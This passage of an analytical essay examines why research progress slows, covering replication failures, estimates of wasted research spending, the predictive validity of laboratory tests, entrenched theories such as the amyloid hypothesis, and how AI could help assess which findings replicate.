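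| Capacity | Time on an accelerator or telescope | Money and years of construction |
| Checking | Tracing a claim back to its measurements | Better records, and AI that finds errors |
| Rules | Safety reviews and the order of a facility's queue | A decision by the institution or government |
| Responsibility | Accepting the remaining risk of an experiment | A decision to delegate |

The only strictly physical limits are the time natural processes take and events that cannot be repeated. Capacity is limited partly by physics, because an accelerator takes time to build, and partly by how much people will pay.

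Rules are the easiest to change on paper, but many of them have a purpose. DeBardeleben notes that release reviews, access controls and facility queues protect safety, security and public trust. Some rules also reflect a physical wait. If a treatment's side effects take two years to appear, a regulator who asks for only six months of follow-up decides sooner but with less evidence. Other delays come only from scheduling. If a safety committee meets every 13 weeks, a proposal waits 6.5 weeks on average for the next meeting, and weekly meetings would remove most of that delay.

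Such delays matter more when thinking is faster. Suppose 40 weeks of the 100-week project go to things other than thinking, and 15 of those are avoidable waits for approval. Removing the waits today would make the project about 1.2 times as fast. If thinking were already 100 times faster, removing them would raise the overall speed-up from 2.5 times to 3.9 times.

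## How much effort unreliable experiments waste

A wrong result can waste more than the effort spent on the experiment that produced it, because other researchers may spend years building on it. Some wrong results are part of the intrinsic difficulty of research, since every measurement varies by chance. Others are friction, because a larger sample, more honest reporting or a better choice of test would have prevented them.

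### Why a positive result can easily be false

In medicine and the social sciences, researchers usually call a result positive, or statistically significant, if chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. About 5% of tests of false hypotheses therefore come out positive. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect.

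Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated the share of positive results that are true from statistical power, the false positive rate and the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, they detect 80 of the true hypotheses and get 45 false positives from the 900 false ones, so 64% of the positive results are true. With 20% power, they detect only 20 true hypotheses but still get 45 false positives, and the share falls to 31%.

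Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, puts the same calculation in terms of odds:

odds that a positive result is true = odds before the study × power ÷ false-positive rate

Before the study, the odds that the hypothesis is true are 100 to 900, or about 0.11. A positive result multiplies these odds by 16 if power is 80%, but only by 4 if power is 20%.

Ioannidis also allows for bias, which turns some results that should have been negative into positive ones. A researcher can introduce bias without inventing data, for example by measuring several outcomes and reporting only the one that worked. The table shows what share of the positive results in the same example are true.

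| | 80% power | 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 64% | 31% |
| Bias turns 10% of negative results positive | 39% | 18% |
| Bias turns 20% of negative results positive | 28% | 14% |
| No bias, and a second study with the same power agrees | 97% | 64% |

Larger samples can't remove bias. If 100 of 1,000 tested hypotheses are true and bias turns a tenth of negative results positive, even studies that otherwise never make a mistake would produce 100 true findings and 90 false ones.

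Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argue in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that repeating the study works much better. But at 20% power, a second study would miss 16 of the 20 true findings, which means many of the effects that fail to recur would be real.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a response to the original paper, agree that there are more false claims than many people suppose. But they consider the proof partly circular, because the original paper's model gives so little weight to evidence that even a combined analysis of many studies can offer only modest support for a finding. Ioannidis (2007) replied under the same title that the share of findings that are true ranges from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, and that even without bias it is probably below half for most research that is neither randomised nor large.

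The share of positive results that are true depends heavily on how many of the tested hypotheses are true, which nobody knows. If half of the hypotheses are true instead of a tenth, 80% of positive results are true even at 20% power. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains that the model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, whereas real effects vary in size. Ioannidis's argument shows how a literature could be mostly wrong, but researchers need new data to find out whether it is.

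### What happened when teams repeated the experiments

Four large projects have repeated published studies with new data. They measured effects in different ways, so the last column allows only a rough comparison.

| Project | Studies repeated | Positive again, in the same direction | Typical size of the new effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 experiments | 36% | About half the original |
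| Cancer biology, 2021 | 50 experiments | 39% | 85% smaller |
| Brazilian biomedicine, 2026 | 45 experiments | 20% | 90% smaller |
| SCORE, social sciences, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | 58% smaller |

The Open Science Collaboration repeated psychology experiments that three leading journals had published in 2008, according to *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research*. Of the original results, 97% had been positive. In 2016, critics led by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert objected that many of the replications used different procedures or different kinds of people, which might explain the failures. Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested this objection in *Many Labs 5* by having experts review new plans for ten of the disputed replications before anyone collected data. The improved versions did hardly better.

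The drug company Bayer reported that it could confirm only 25% of the 67 academic papers it examined, and Amgen only six of 53 cancer studies. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology later set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, but completed only 50 experiments from 23 papers. One obstacle, described in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021), was that the data needed to calculate the size of the effect were not public for 189 of the 193 experiments.

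*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 158 effects the project measured. The team finished only a quarter of the planned experiments, so the 39% in the table may not represent the rest. It could be too high if clearly described experiments were both easier to repeat and more reliable.

*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) looked at ordinary research instead of famous papers. It drew on papers from 1998 to 2017 that used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. Fifty-six laboratories completed 143 replications. A committee that could not see the results accepted 90 of the replications as valid, covering 45 experiments.

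Replication success rates ranged from 20% to 44% across five criteria. The two groups differed by 80% in the typical original experiment and by 8% in the typical replication. But measurements, especially of gene activity, also varied much more in the replications, which left some of them with too little statistical power. Counting only the 35 experiments with adequate power raises the share that came out positive again from 20% to 26%.

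Replications of the same experiment agreed with one another somewhat better than they agreed with the original, which suggests that part of the problem is that researchers and journals select positive results for publication. But the replications still differed a great deal from one another. The Brazilian team points out that the replicating laboratories resemble those that did the original work, so Brazilian researchers have trouble reproducing one another's findings whether the original results or the replications are right.

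The newest and broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to study the credibility of the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most replications were large, with a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the size first reported.

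Tyner and colleagues also applied 13 definitions of success, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the old and new data, so that the original result counts towards its own confirmation. The lowest comes from requiring the original estimate to fall within the replication's margin of error. By that standard, a study fails if its effect is real but much smaller than reported.

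People can also disagree about whether a study is a replication. If a 2009 experiment on American voters used a picture of President Obama, a team repeating it today could use a picture of Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

For these reasons, the share of original findings that were true can differ from the 49% success rate. A replication of a false finding should come out positive in the original direction about 2.5% of the time. If the replications detected nearly every real effect, about 48% of the original findings were true. If they detected only 70% of real effects, because those effects were much smaller than reported, about 69% were true.

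Exaggerated effects also make later studies less reliable. The median correlation in the SCORE papers was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. A team that trusts a published correlation of 0.25 and wants 80% power will recruit about 123 people. If the true correlation is 0.10, the team would have needed about 780 people, and its study has only about 20% power, as in the weak case in Ioannidis's model.

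The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises two other kinds of checks in SCORE. In the first, teams repeated the original analysis on the original data and got at least approximately the same result for 74% of 143 papers. The rate was 91% for papers with shared data and code, and 38% for papers whose data the teams had to rebuild from public sources. In the second, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, using methods they chose themselves. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of analyses and the opposite one in 2%.

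Unreliable research can help explain falling research productivity only if research has become less reliable over time, and none of this evidence shows that it has. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication rates between 2009 and 2018, but ten years and 164 papers are too few to rule out a modest trend. Journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data.

### Putting a price on the waste

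In 2009 Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou, two researchers in evidence-based medicine, estimated that more than 85% of investment in biomedical research is wasted. They reasoned that about half of studies have serious avoidable flaws in their design, half never appear in full, and half of published reports are too incomplete or biased to use. If each problem halves what is left,

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

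survives, and 87.5% is lost.

This calculation assumes that the three problems occur independently. But a team that designs a study badly may well also be more likely to leave it unpublished or describe it poorly. If the same half of studies had all three problems, the waste would be 50%. The calculation also treats a flawed study as worthless, although a trial with a weak design can still reveal a dangerous side effect. One of the three halvings is for unpublished results, which are more a problem of communication than of reliability. Without that halving, the estimate falls to 75%.

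Preclinical research is the laboratory and animal work that comes before trials in people. In *The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research*, Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe (2015) estimated that the United States spends about $28 billion a year on preclinical research that others cannot reproduce. They put the share of such research at just over half, which implies total spending of about $56 billion. The dollar estimate is proportional to that share, so it would be $19 billion if a third of the work were irreproducible and $42 billion if three quarters were. As the replication projects show, the share can double or more depending on the definition of success.

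Both estimates leave out the cost of later projects that rely on a false result, so they could be too low as well as too high. A laboratory that spends $200,000 on a false finding may lead five others to spend as much following it up.

Money spent on a finding that later fails to replicate isn't always wasted. Tyner and colleagues point out that a replication can fail by chance, or because the two studies differed in some way that nobody recognised as important. They also say that nobody knows the best rate of replication, since researchers looking for discoveries should expect many false leads and an occasional large reward.

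The example of 1,000 hypotheses shows why a high failure rate can be efficient. A study with 80% power needs about 6.3 times as many participants as one with 20% power. Suppose the smaller study takes one unit of effort, and researchers use a large study to retest every positive result.

| First round | Positive results | True findings that survive the retest | Total cost | Cost per surviving true finding |
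|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small studies (20% power) | 65, of which 31% are true | 16 | 1,410 | 88 |
| Large studies (80% power) | 125, of which 64% are true | 64 | 7,090 | 111 |

More than two thirds of the positive results from the first round of small studies are false, yet each confirmed discovery takes fewer resources. Small studies also miss most of the true hypotheses, so they make sense only if researchers have plenty of other ideas to test. The example leaves out fixed costs and bias, and it holds only if somebody retests a positive result before others build on it. Often nobody does, so much of the waste comes from treating a first result as settled.

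If these estimates are right, they put an upper limit on what reform could achieve. If half of all effort is wasted, removing the waste would double useful research, and if 87.5% is wasted, it would multiply it by eight. Either gain would be large, but smaller than the 41-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured for the US economy.

### Reliable tests that predict the wrong thing

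A result can replicate every time and still be of little use. A drug may shrink tumours in a particular strain of mouse in every laboratory that tries it, but do nothing for patients. The usefulness of a result also depends on the test's predictive validity, or how closely its results track the outcome people care about.

*Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares laboratory research on cancer to a huge diagnostic machine for identifying which treatments should go on to trials in people. The replication results suggest that many of the treatments selected this way don't merit trials. Kane and Kimmelman add that nobody has established how often the research screens out treatments that would have worked. According to *Enhancing reproducibility using interprofessional team best practices*, most drugs that fail do so in phase II, the first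 stage of trials to look closely at whether a drug works in patients, and they fail because they don't work well enough.

In a 2016 paper, *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled the search for new drugs. In their model, each compound has an unknown true value in patients and a score in a laboratory test. The correlation between the two is the test's predictive validity. Researchers screen many compounds and pursue those with the highest scores. Scannell and Bosley found that raising the correlation by 0.1 can matter as much as screening ten or even 100 times as many compounds.

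A simplified version shows why. If both values follow a bell curve and researchers pick the single compound with the highest score, its average true value is

predictive validity × expected highest score among the compounds

where both values are in standard deviations above the average. The highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, but the highest of 10,000 is only about 3.85, because extreme values are so rare. The table gives the average true value of the chosen compound.

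| Predictive validity | 1,000 compounds | 10,000 compounds | 100,000 compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

A company that improves its test from 0.5 to 0.6 does slightly better screening 1,000 compounds than it would have done screening 10,000 with the old test. Improving the test from 0.4 to 0.6 helps more than screening 100 times as many compounds.

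Scannell and Bosley use this to explain why the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though making and testing compounds became far cheaper. They suggest that the industry gradually used up its best tests. An animal or laboratory model that predicts patients' responses well soon leads to good drugs, and the disease then stops attracting research money. Companies move on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which their models are much worse.

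If Scannell and Bosley are right, the rising cost of new drugs is partly intrinsic, because the remaining diseases are harder to imitate in a laboratory. It is also partly friction if companies kept buying faster screening machines when better laboratory models would have helped more. In their mathematical model, a modest decline in predictive validity could cancel a huge gain in screening speed, but they only hypothesize that validity has declined. Other causes, such as stricter regulation and competition from good existing drugs, would also raise the cost.

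### What a more capable reasoner could recover

A more capable reasoner could waste less effort by knowing which findings to distrust. People can already do this to some extent. In SCORE, groups of human forecasters were 76% to 78% accurate, on the best measures, at predicting whether claims would replicate. The three AI systems that teams built for the programme did much worse, and *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they failed to tell replicable claims from the rest. Andrew Tyner told The New York Times (2026) that such predictions were "still not that impressive".

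Newer systems have done better, though unevenly. The Center for Open Science ran a three-round public competition and graded entries by Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the claims rated highest | Replication rate of the claims rated lowest |
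|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | Four points higher than the lowest | About half |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The highest and lowest ratings are the top and bottom fifths of each team's forecasts. In round two, claims in the top fifth replicated 78% of the time, compared with 55% for all claims, so a reader would have done better to build only on the top fifth. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* attributes the weaker results in round three mainly to overconfident forecasts. The claims in that round also came from a different project, on health behaviour, and fewer of them replicated.

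According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, models would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a practical way of evaluating research. A forecaster who gives every study either a 72% or a 28% chance of replicating scores about 0.20 if the studies replicate at those rates. That accuracy would be useful for deciding which studies to repeat first, but more than a quarter of the forecasts would still favor the wrong outcome.

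An AI system could also look for mistakes in the papers themselves. Two projects that Narayanan and Kapoor mention, Black Spatula and YesNoError, try to do this. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues tested the approach in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, using 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the other problems may have been real errors that nobody had noticed. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

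Automated reanalysis is more advanced. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 the papers and data from 180 studies and had it write and run its own analysis. It produced a usable estimate for 169 of them. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of those 169, but came very close to the original effect size in only 24%.

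For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model with human analysts from a project in which 507 people had spent several years reanalysing 100 papers. The model agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the humans in 83%. Higher agreement doesn't mean the model was more accurate, because a system that always agreed with the published paper would score 100% and never find an error. The humans were also free to choose other reasonable methods, whereas the model was given the paper and told to test its claim.

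The result shows that AI can do much of the work of reanalysis, which would let journals check far more papers before publishing them. It doesn't show how many real errors these checks would catch. An experimenter could measure that by planting mistakes in the data or code of sound studies, then counting how many the system finds and how often it reports a mistake where there is none.

Reanalysis can recover only some of the waste. Of Freedman and colleagues' $28 billion, about $7 billion comes from faulty data analysis and reporting, according to *Reproducible image handling and analysis*. The rest arises earlier, in study design and in laboratory materials and procedures. Reanalysis also requires the data, which SCORE found available for only 24% of the 600 papers it checked. Some of the missing data may still be on somebody's computer, but reasoning cannot recover data that a laboratory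 never collected, such as measurements of a drug's effect on female mice.

Better design could prevent more waste than later checking. A good reasoner would expect a published effect to shrink and plan for 780 participants instead of 123. It might also see that a proposed experiment could not distinguish between two theories and choose a different experiment. But the replication projects suggest that planning has limits. The Brazilian laboratories departed from their agreed plans in 95% of replications, most often because cells or animals behaved unexpectedly, and many said they could not have foreseen the problem without experience with that system. A more capable reasoner might foresee more of these problems, but it would probably still need pilot experiments.

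A similar shortage of data makes it hard to improve predictive validity. To measure how well an animal model predicts patients' responses, researchers need drugs that have been tested in both the model and patients. Suppose 20 such drugs exist for a disease, and the results in animals and patients have a correlation of 0.5. The true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.07 and 0.77, so the data can't show whether another model with a correlation of 0.6 is better. Telling 0.5 from 0.6 reliably would take nearly 400 drugs. A reasoner that understood the biology of the disease might still pick the better model, but confirming the choice would take more trials in patients.

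## How long entrenched models hold a field back

Even an accurate result does little good if researchers explain it away to save a theory they already hold. An entrenched model is a theory or method that keeps guiding a field's work after the evidence justifies considering alternatives seriously. The physicist Max Planck thought such models last as long as their supporters do, writing that a new scientific truth triumphs "because its opponents eventually die" and a younger generation grows up with it. Yudkowsky cites this as one sign that people are the obstacle in science.

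### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) report in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that earlier studies found little sign that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than newcomers do. They instead tested Planck's idea on ordinary biomedical research, where approaches compete and no single discovery settles the matter. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

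For each paper from a star's laboratory in the last five years of her life, the team used a subject-matching program to collect closely related papers by any author. This gave 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star. The team also built 31,142 comparison subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, so later differences between them give a reasonable estimate of the deaths' effect.

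After a star died, papers by her former co-authors fell by 20.7% and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. People who had never worked with the star wrote about 3.3 papers a year in a typical subfield, so the rise amounts to one extra paper every three or four years. But many of the extra papers were influential. The number of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom half rose by almost nothing. Most of the people who wrote the extra papers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream questions, using newer ideas from elsewhere.

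If others publish 38% more top papers after a star dies, this suggests that her presence had deterred about 27% of the top papers they would otherwise have published. This leaves out the star's own papers, which may be worth more than the ones she deters.

Stars seem to keep outsiders away mostly without trying. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant review panel, and another three edited journals. After a star's death, papers by others rose 13% if the star had been in the more-cited half of the group, but only 4% if the star had been in the other half. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in her own subfield. Weaker evidence suggests that her collaborators can keep discouraging newcomers after her death if they sit on grant panels or hold much of the subfield's funding.

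In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published article is more cautious and draws no policy conclusions. The newcomers didn't write more papers in total, so their work on the star's topics replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Their papers also didn't overturn what the subfield believed. The study is good evidence that eminent scientists influence which ideas get considered, but it doesn't show that the stars' own theories were wrong or how many years better theories were delayed.

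### Crowded fields

A field can also become stuck without a dominant person. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected readers facing too many papers to fall back on the famous ones, and authors to present new work as an extension of those papers to get it read. They also expected new ideas to compete for attention, so that none could gradually win over the field.

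The citation patterns fit these predictions. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%. Chu and Evans also compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order doesn't change. The correlation was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

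Chu and Evans report in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a tenfold increase in a field's size raises the correlation by 0.09 after adjusting for calendar year, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The adjustment matters because large fields are often old, so age could otherwise explain the pattern. Individual scientists also change their citation habits. As electrical engineering grew tenfold, citations by the same author became about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 0.1% of papers. This is evidence against Planck's account, in which a field changes as new scientists replace old ones.

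Some of the stability may be a statistical effect. In a small field, the 50th most-cited paper may receive only a handful of citations a year, and one or two more can move it many places. In a large field the counts are higher, so chance changes the order less. Physics Today's *It's all too much* raises a different objection, that the most-cited papers may not be the great theoretical advances Chu and Evans take them to be. The most-cited paper in a 2014 ranking describes a way to measure protein. Chemists who cite it every year may disagree about everything else. Chu and Evans make a good case that attention narrows as fields grow, but a stable list of most-cited papers is weak evidence that researchers in a field believe something false.

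### Why scientists are right to resist most challenges

Several philosophers of science have defended this resistance. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists need a shared framework to study nature in enough detail. Someone who expects a precise result is more likely to notice when it fails to appear. On this view, commitment to the old theory helps produce the evidence that eventually overturns it.

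The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces during the First World War, and leading scientists rejected it for decades before it gained acceptance. In a 1963 article in *Science*, he nevertheless defended the system that had rejected it. He argued that journals and universities have to turn away many bad ideas, and that they can't do so without occasionally turning away a good one.

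Imre Lakatos tried to define when sticking with a theory stops being reasonable. He thought scientists could reasonably protect a theory's central claims by adjusting the assumptions around them, as long as the adjustments led to new predictions that turned out to be true. Astronomers did this when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they searched for another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. It did not exist, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory.

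The astronomers who looked for Vulcan were being sensible, because the same reasoning had just worked. Lakatos's rule is therefore easier to apply in hindsight than at the time. It is still useful as a warning sign. A theory is in trouble when its supporters keep explaining failures and never predict anything new.

### Settling on the worse option too early

Resistance has another benefit, which the philosopher Kevin Zollman explored in computer models in 2007 and 2010. The simulated scientists choose between two treatments, one of which is better. In each round, every scientist uses the treatment she thinks is better and counts how many patients recover. She then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. If everyone comes to prefer the worse treatment, they all stop using the better one, so they get no new evidence about it and never discover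 their mistake.

Zollman found that groups in which everyone sees everyone else's results reach agreement sooner. But they agree on the worse treatment more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist hears only from two neighbours. When results spread slowly, a few scientists keep testing an option that others have already dropped.

Pooling results can make it more likely that every laboratory abandons a better treatment. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%. Three laboratories each try the new one on ten patients and give it up if fewer than half recover. If they pool their results, there is about a 10% chance that fewer than 15 of the 30 patients recover and all three laboratories give up. If they work separately, each has a 17% chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only about 0.5%, so at least one will almost certainly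 continue and can later persuade the others. However, there is a 42% chance that at least one laboratory goes back to the worse treatment in the meantime.

Stubborn scientists can protect a field in the same way, since they keep pursuing an option after a few bad results. Zollman found that a group does badly if its members are both stubborn and communicate poorly, because it stays divided for too long.

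Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that poor communication helps a group only when the problem is hard because there are few researchers, samples are small or the treatments differ very little. On easier problems, well-connected groups are about as accurate and reach an answer faster. Zollman's result therefore supports keeping some people working on an unpopular option, but it is a weak argument for stopping scientists from sharing their results.

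### Stomach ulcers

Zollman used the history of ulcer research as an example. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers mainly on stomach acid, and many thought stress contributed. The table shows how the rival idea that a bacterium caused ulcers gained support.

| Year | What researchers did or found |
|---|---|
| 1940 | Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron saw spiral bacteria in more than a third of the stomach specimens they examined |
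| 1954 | Eddy Palmer looked at biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and saw no such bacteria |
| 1979 | Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in an inflamed stomach |
| 1982 | Warren and Barry Marshall grew the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the laboratory |
| 1984 | They reported finding it in all 13 of their patients with ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach |
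| 1985 | Marshall reported that he had swallowed the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach, though no ulcer |
| 1988 | In a trial by Marshall and colleagues, ulcers returned within a year in 21% of patients who had lost the infection and 84% of those who still had it |
| 1993 | In a randomised trial in Vienna, ulcers returned in 8% of patients given antibiotics and 86% of those given a placebo |
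| 1994 | An expert panel at the NIH recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients |

The longest delay came before Warren saw the bacterium under his microscope. Palmer's study was far larger than earlier ones, and it persuaded most researchers that bacteria didn't live in the stomach. But he used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly. Few people kept looking, so the error lasted about 25 years. Something similar happens in Zollman's model when one unlucky result reaches everybody. Part of the delay was intrinsic, because fresh samples from living patients were much harder to take until flexible endoscopes became common during those years.

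Doctors had good reasons in 1984 to doubt that the bacterium caused ulcers, although the decade that followed looks more like Planck's story and is often told that way. Many people without ulcers also carried the bacterium, and it might simply have moved into tissue that was already damaged. Marshall's experiment on himself answered part of the second objection. To show that killing the bacterium cured ulcers, researchers had to treat patients and then wait a year to see whether the ulcers came back. The 1988 comparison was striking, but patients who lost the infection might have differed from the rest in other ways. Entrenchment could account for six years of delay if that trial should have settled the matter, but only about one if the Vienna trial was needed.

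Practice changed more slowly than expert opinion. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that in 1995 only about 5% of ulcer patients received antibiotics.

The older view that stress causes ulcers was wrong about the main cause and the best treatment, but it may have been right that stress contributes. Most people infected with *Helicobacter pylori* never develop an ulcer, and a 2015 Danish study by Susan Levenstein and colleagues found that people under more stress were more likely to get one, whether or not they were infected. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* therefore goes a little too far in listing the link between stress and ulcers among errors that became received wisdom.

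### The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease

A one-year trial could decide between the ulcer theories, but Alzheimer's researchers have no test as quick or as clear. Patients' brains contain plaques, clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta. George Glenner and Caine Wong identified the fragment in 1984, and in 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that its build-up starts the disease and leads to the other damage. Most attempts to develop drugs to slow the disease soon followed this hypothesis.

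The best evidence for the amyloid hypothesis is genetic. Some families develop Alzheimer's disease in middle age, and the mutations responsible affect either the protein that amyloid-beta comes from or the enzyme that cuts it out. People with Down syndrome have a third copy of the gene for that protein and often develop the disease early. The hypothesis also implies that people who make less amyloid-beta should be protected. In 2012 Thorlakur Jonsson and colleagues reported that Icelanders with a rare mutation that reduces its production had less Alzheimer's disease, which made this a successful new prediction of the kind Lakatos wanted.

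The evidence from older patients gave the amyloid model less support. Many old people have amyloid plaques but no dementia, and symptoms correlate more closely with another protein, tau, than with amyloid. Drug trials then failed repeatedly. In 2010, semagacestat, which reduced the production of amyloid-beta, left patients worse off than a placebo did. The antibodies bapineuzumab and solanezumab failed in large trials in 2012. Verubecestat lowered amyloid-beta in the fluid around the brain by more than 60% but did not improve patients' memory or daily functioning.

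Supporters had an explanation each time. Semagacestat also interfered with other proteins, the early antibodies removed little plaque, and patients received treatment too late. These could have been excuses for a failing theory, but they also implied that an antibody would help if it cleared most of the plaque early in the disease, and two later antibodies did help a little.

In the main trial of lecanemab, which US regulators approved in 2023, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease received the antibody or a placebo for 18 months. Doctors scored their symptoms on an 18-point scale. The placebo group worsened by 1.66 points and the treated group by 1.21, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. Treated patients were as ill after 18 months as the placebo group had been after about 13. About one in eight treated patients showed brain swelling on scans, compared with one in 60 on placebo. Donanemab,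 approved in 2024, had a somewhat larger effect and caused more swelling.

Critics point out that doctors usually notice a change on this scale only when it reaches about one point. Defenders reply that the threshold applies to one person's decline, not to an average difference between groups, and that the benefit may grow over time. Both sides can explain the result. Removing amyloid from people who already have symptoms should help only slightly if amyloid starts a process that later continues by itself, or if it is one minor cause among several.

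The two accounts differ about prevention. In 2025 Randall Bateman and colleagues reported on people with inherited mutations who had taken another plaque-clearing antibody for about eight years, starting before they had symptoms. Their risk of developing symptoms was about half what the team expected. The group had only 22 people and no randomised comparison, so the result is promising but weak. Solanezumab failed in a large prevention trial in 2023, though it doesn't clear plaques. A convincing test needs many healthy people and several years of treatment, and that wait is intrinsic to studying prevention.

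Whether the field gave amyloid too much of its money and attention is a separate question. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT that scientists with other theories had struggled for years to win grants and publish in leading journals. Their accounts agree, but they come from rejected applicants, and most applicants are rejected. A widely cited 2006 paper on one form of amyloid-beta contained manipulated images and was retracted in 2024. It misled some laboratories, but the genetic case for the amyloid hypothesis never depended on it.

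The evidence supports amyloid as a cause of at least some Alzheimer's disease, but gives much less support for testing so many similar drugs against it while other approaches received little money. A funder can think a theory is probably right and still put a third of the budget elsewhere. If amyloid was entrenched, the field lost the progress that the neglected approaches would have made, and nobody can measure that loss without knowing which of them would have worked.

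### How fast an ideal reasoner would change its mind

Scientists can be slow to accept a new theory even when vanity and career interests play no part. After each result, an ideal reasoner would multiply the odds on the new theory by how many times more likely that result is under the new theory than under the old one. A positive study multiplies the odds in the same way in Pauker's formula.

Suppose the odds are 1 to 99 that a new theory is right, and an experiment gives a result that is three times as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. After four such results, the odds are 81 to 99. After five, they are 243 to 99, so the theory is more likely to be right than wrong.

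Published reports are less reliable than this, as the low replication rates in several fields show. Suppose each report has only a 20% chance of being informative. If it is informative, it supports the new theory with probability 0.9 when that theory is true and 0.3 when the old one is. If it is uninformative, it supports the new theory half the time whichever is true. The chance of a supporting report is then

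0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 if the new theory is true

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46 if the old theory is true

Each supporting report multiplies the odds by 0.58 ÷ 0.46, or about 1.26, instead of by three. It now takes 20 of them to pass even odds.

The calculation assumes that the reports are independent, meaning that if we knew which theory was true, the outcome of one report wouldn't help us predict the outcome of another. Twenty papers from laboratories that all use the same faulty stain would deserve much less weight.

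Twenty is also optimistic, because it assumes that every report favours the new theory. Even if the theory is true, 42% of reports will count against it, and each of those multiplies its odds by about 0.78. A typical run of 100 reports therefore multiplies the odds by only about 18, and it takes around 160 reports to raise odds of 1:99 to even. If the reasoner could tell which reports were informative, about 29 would be enough. A more capable reasoner could therefore change its mind several times faster than today's scientists by judging reliability better, without being less cautious.

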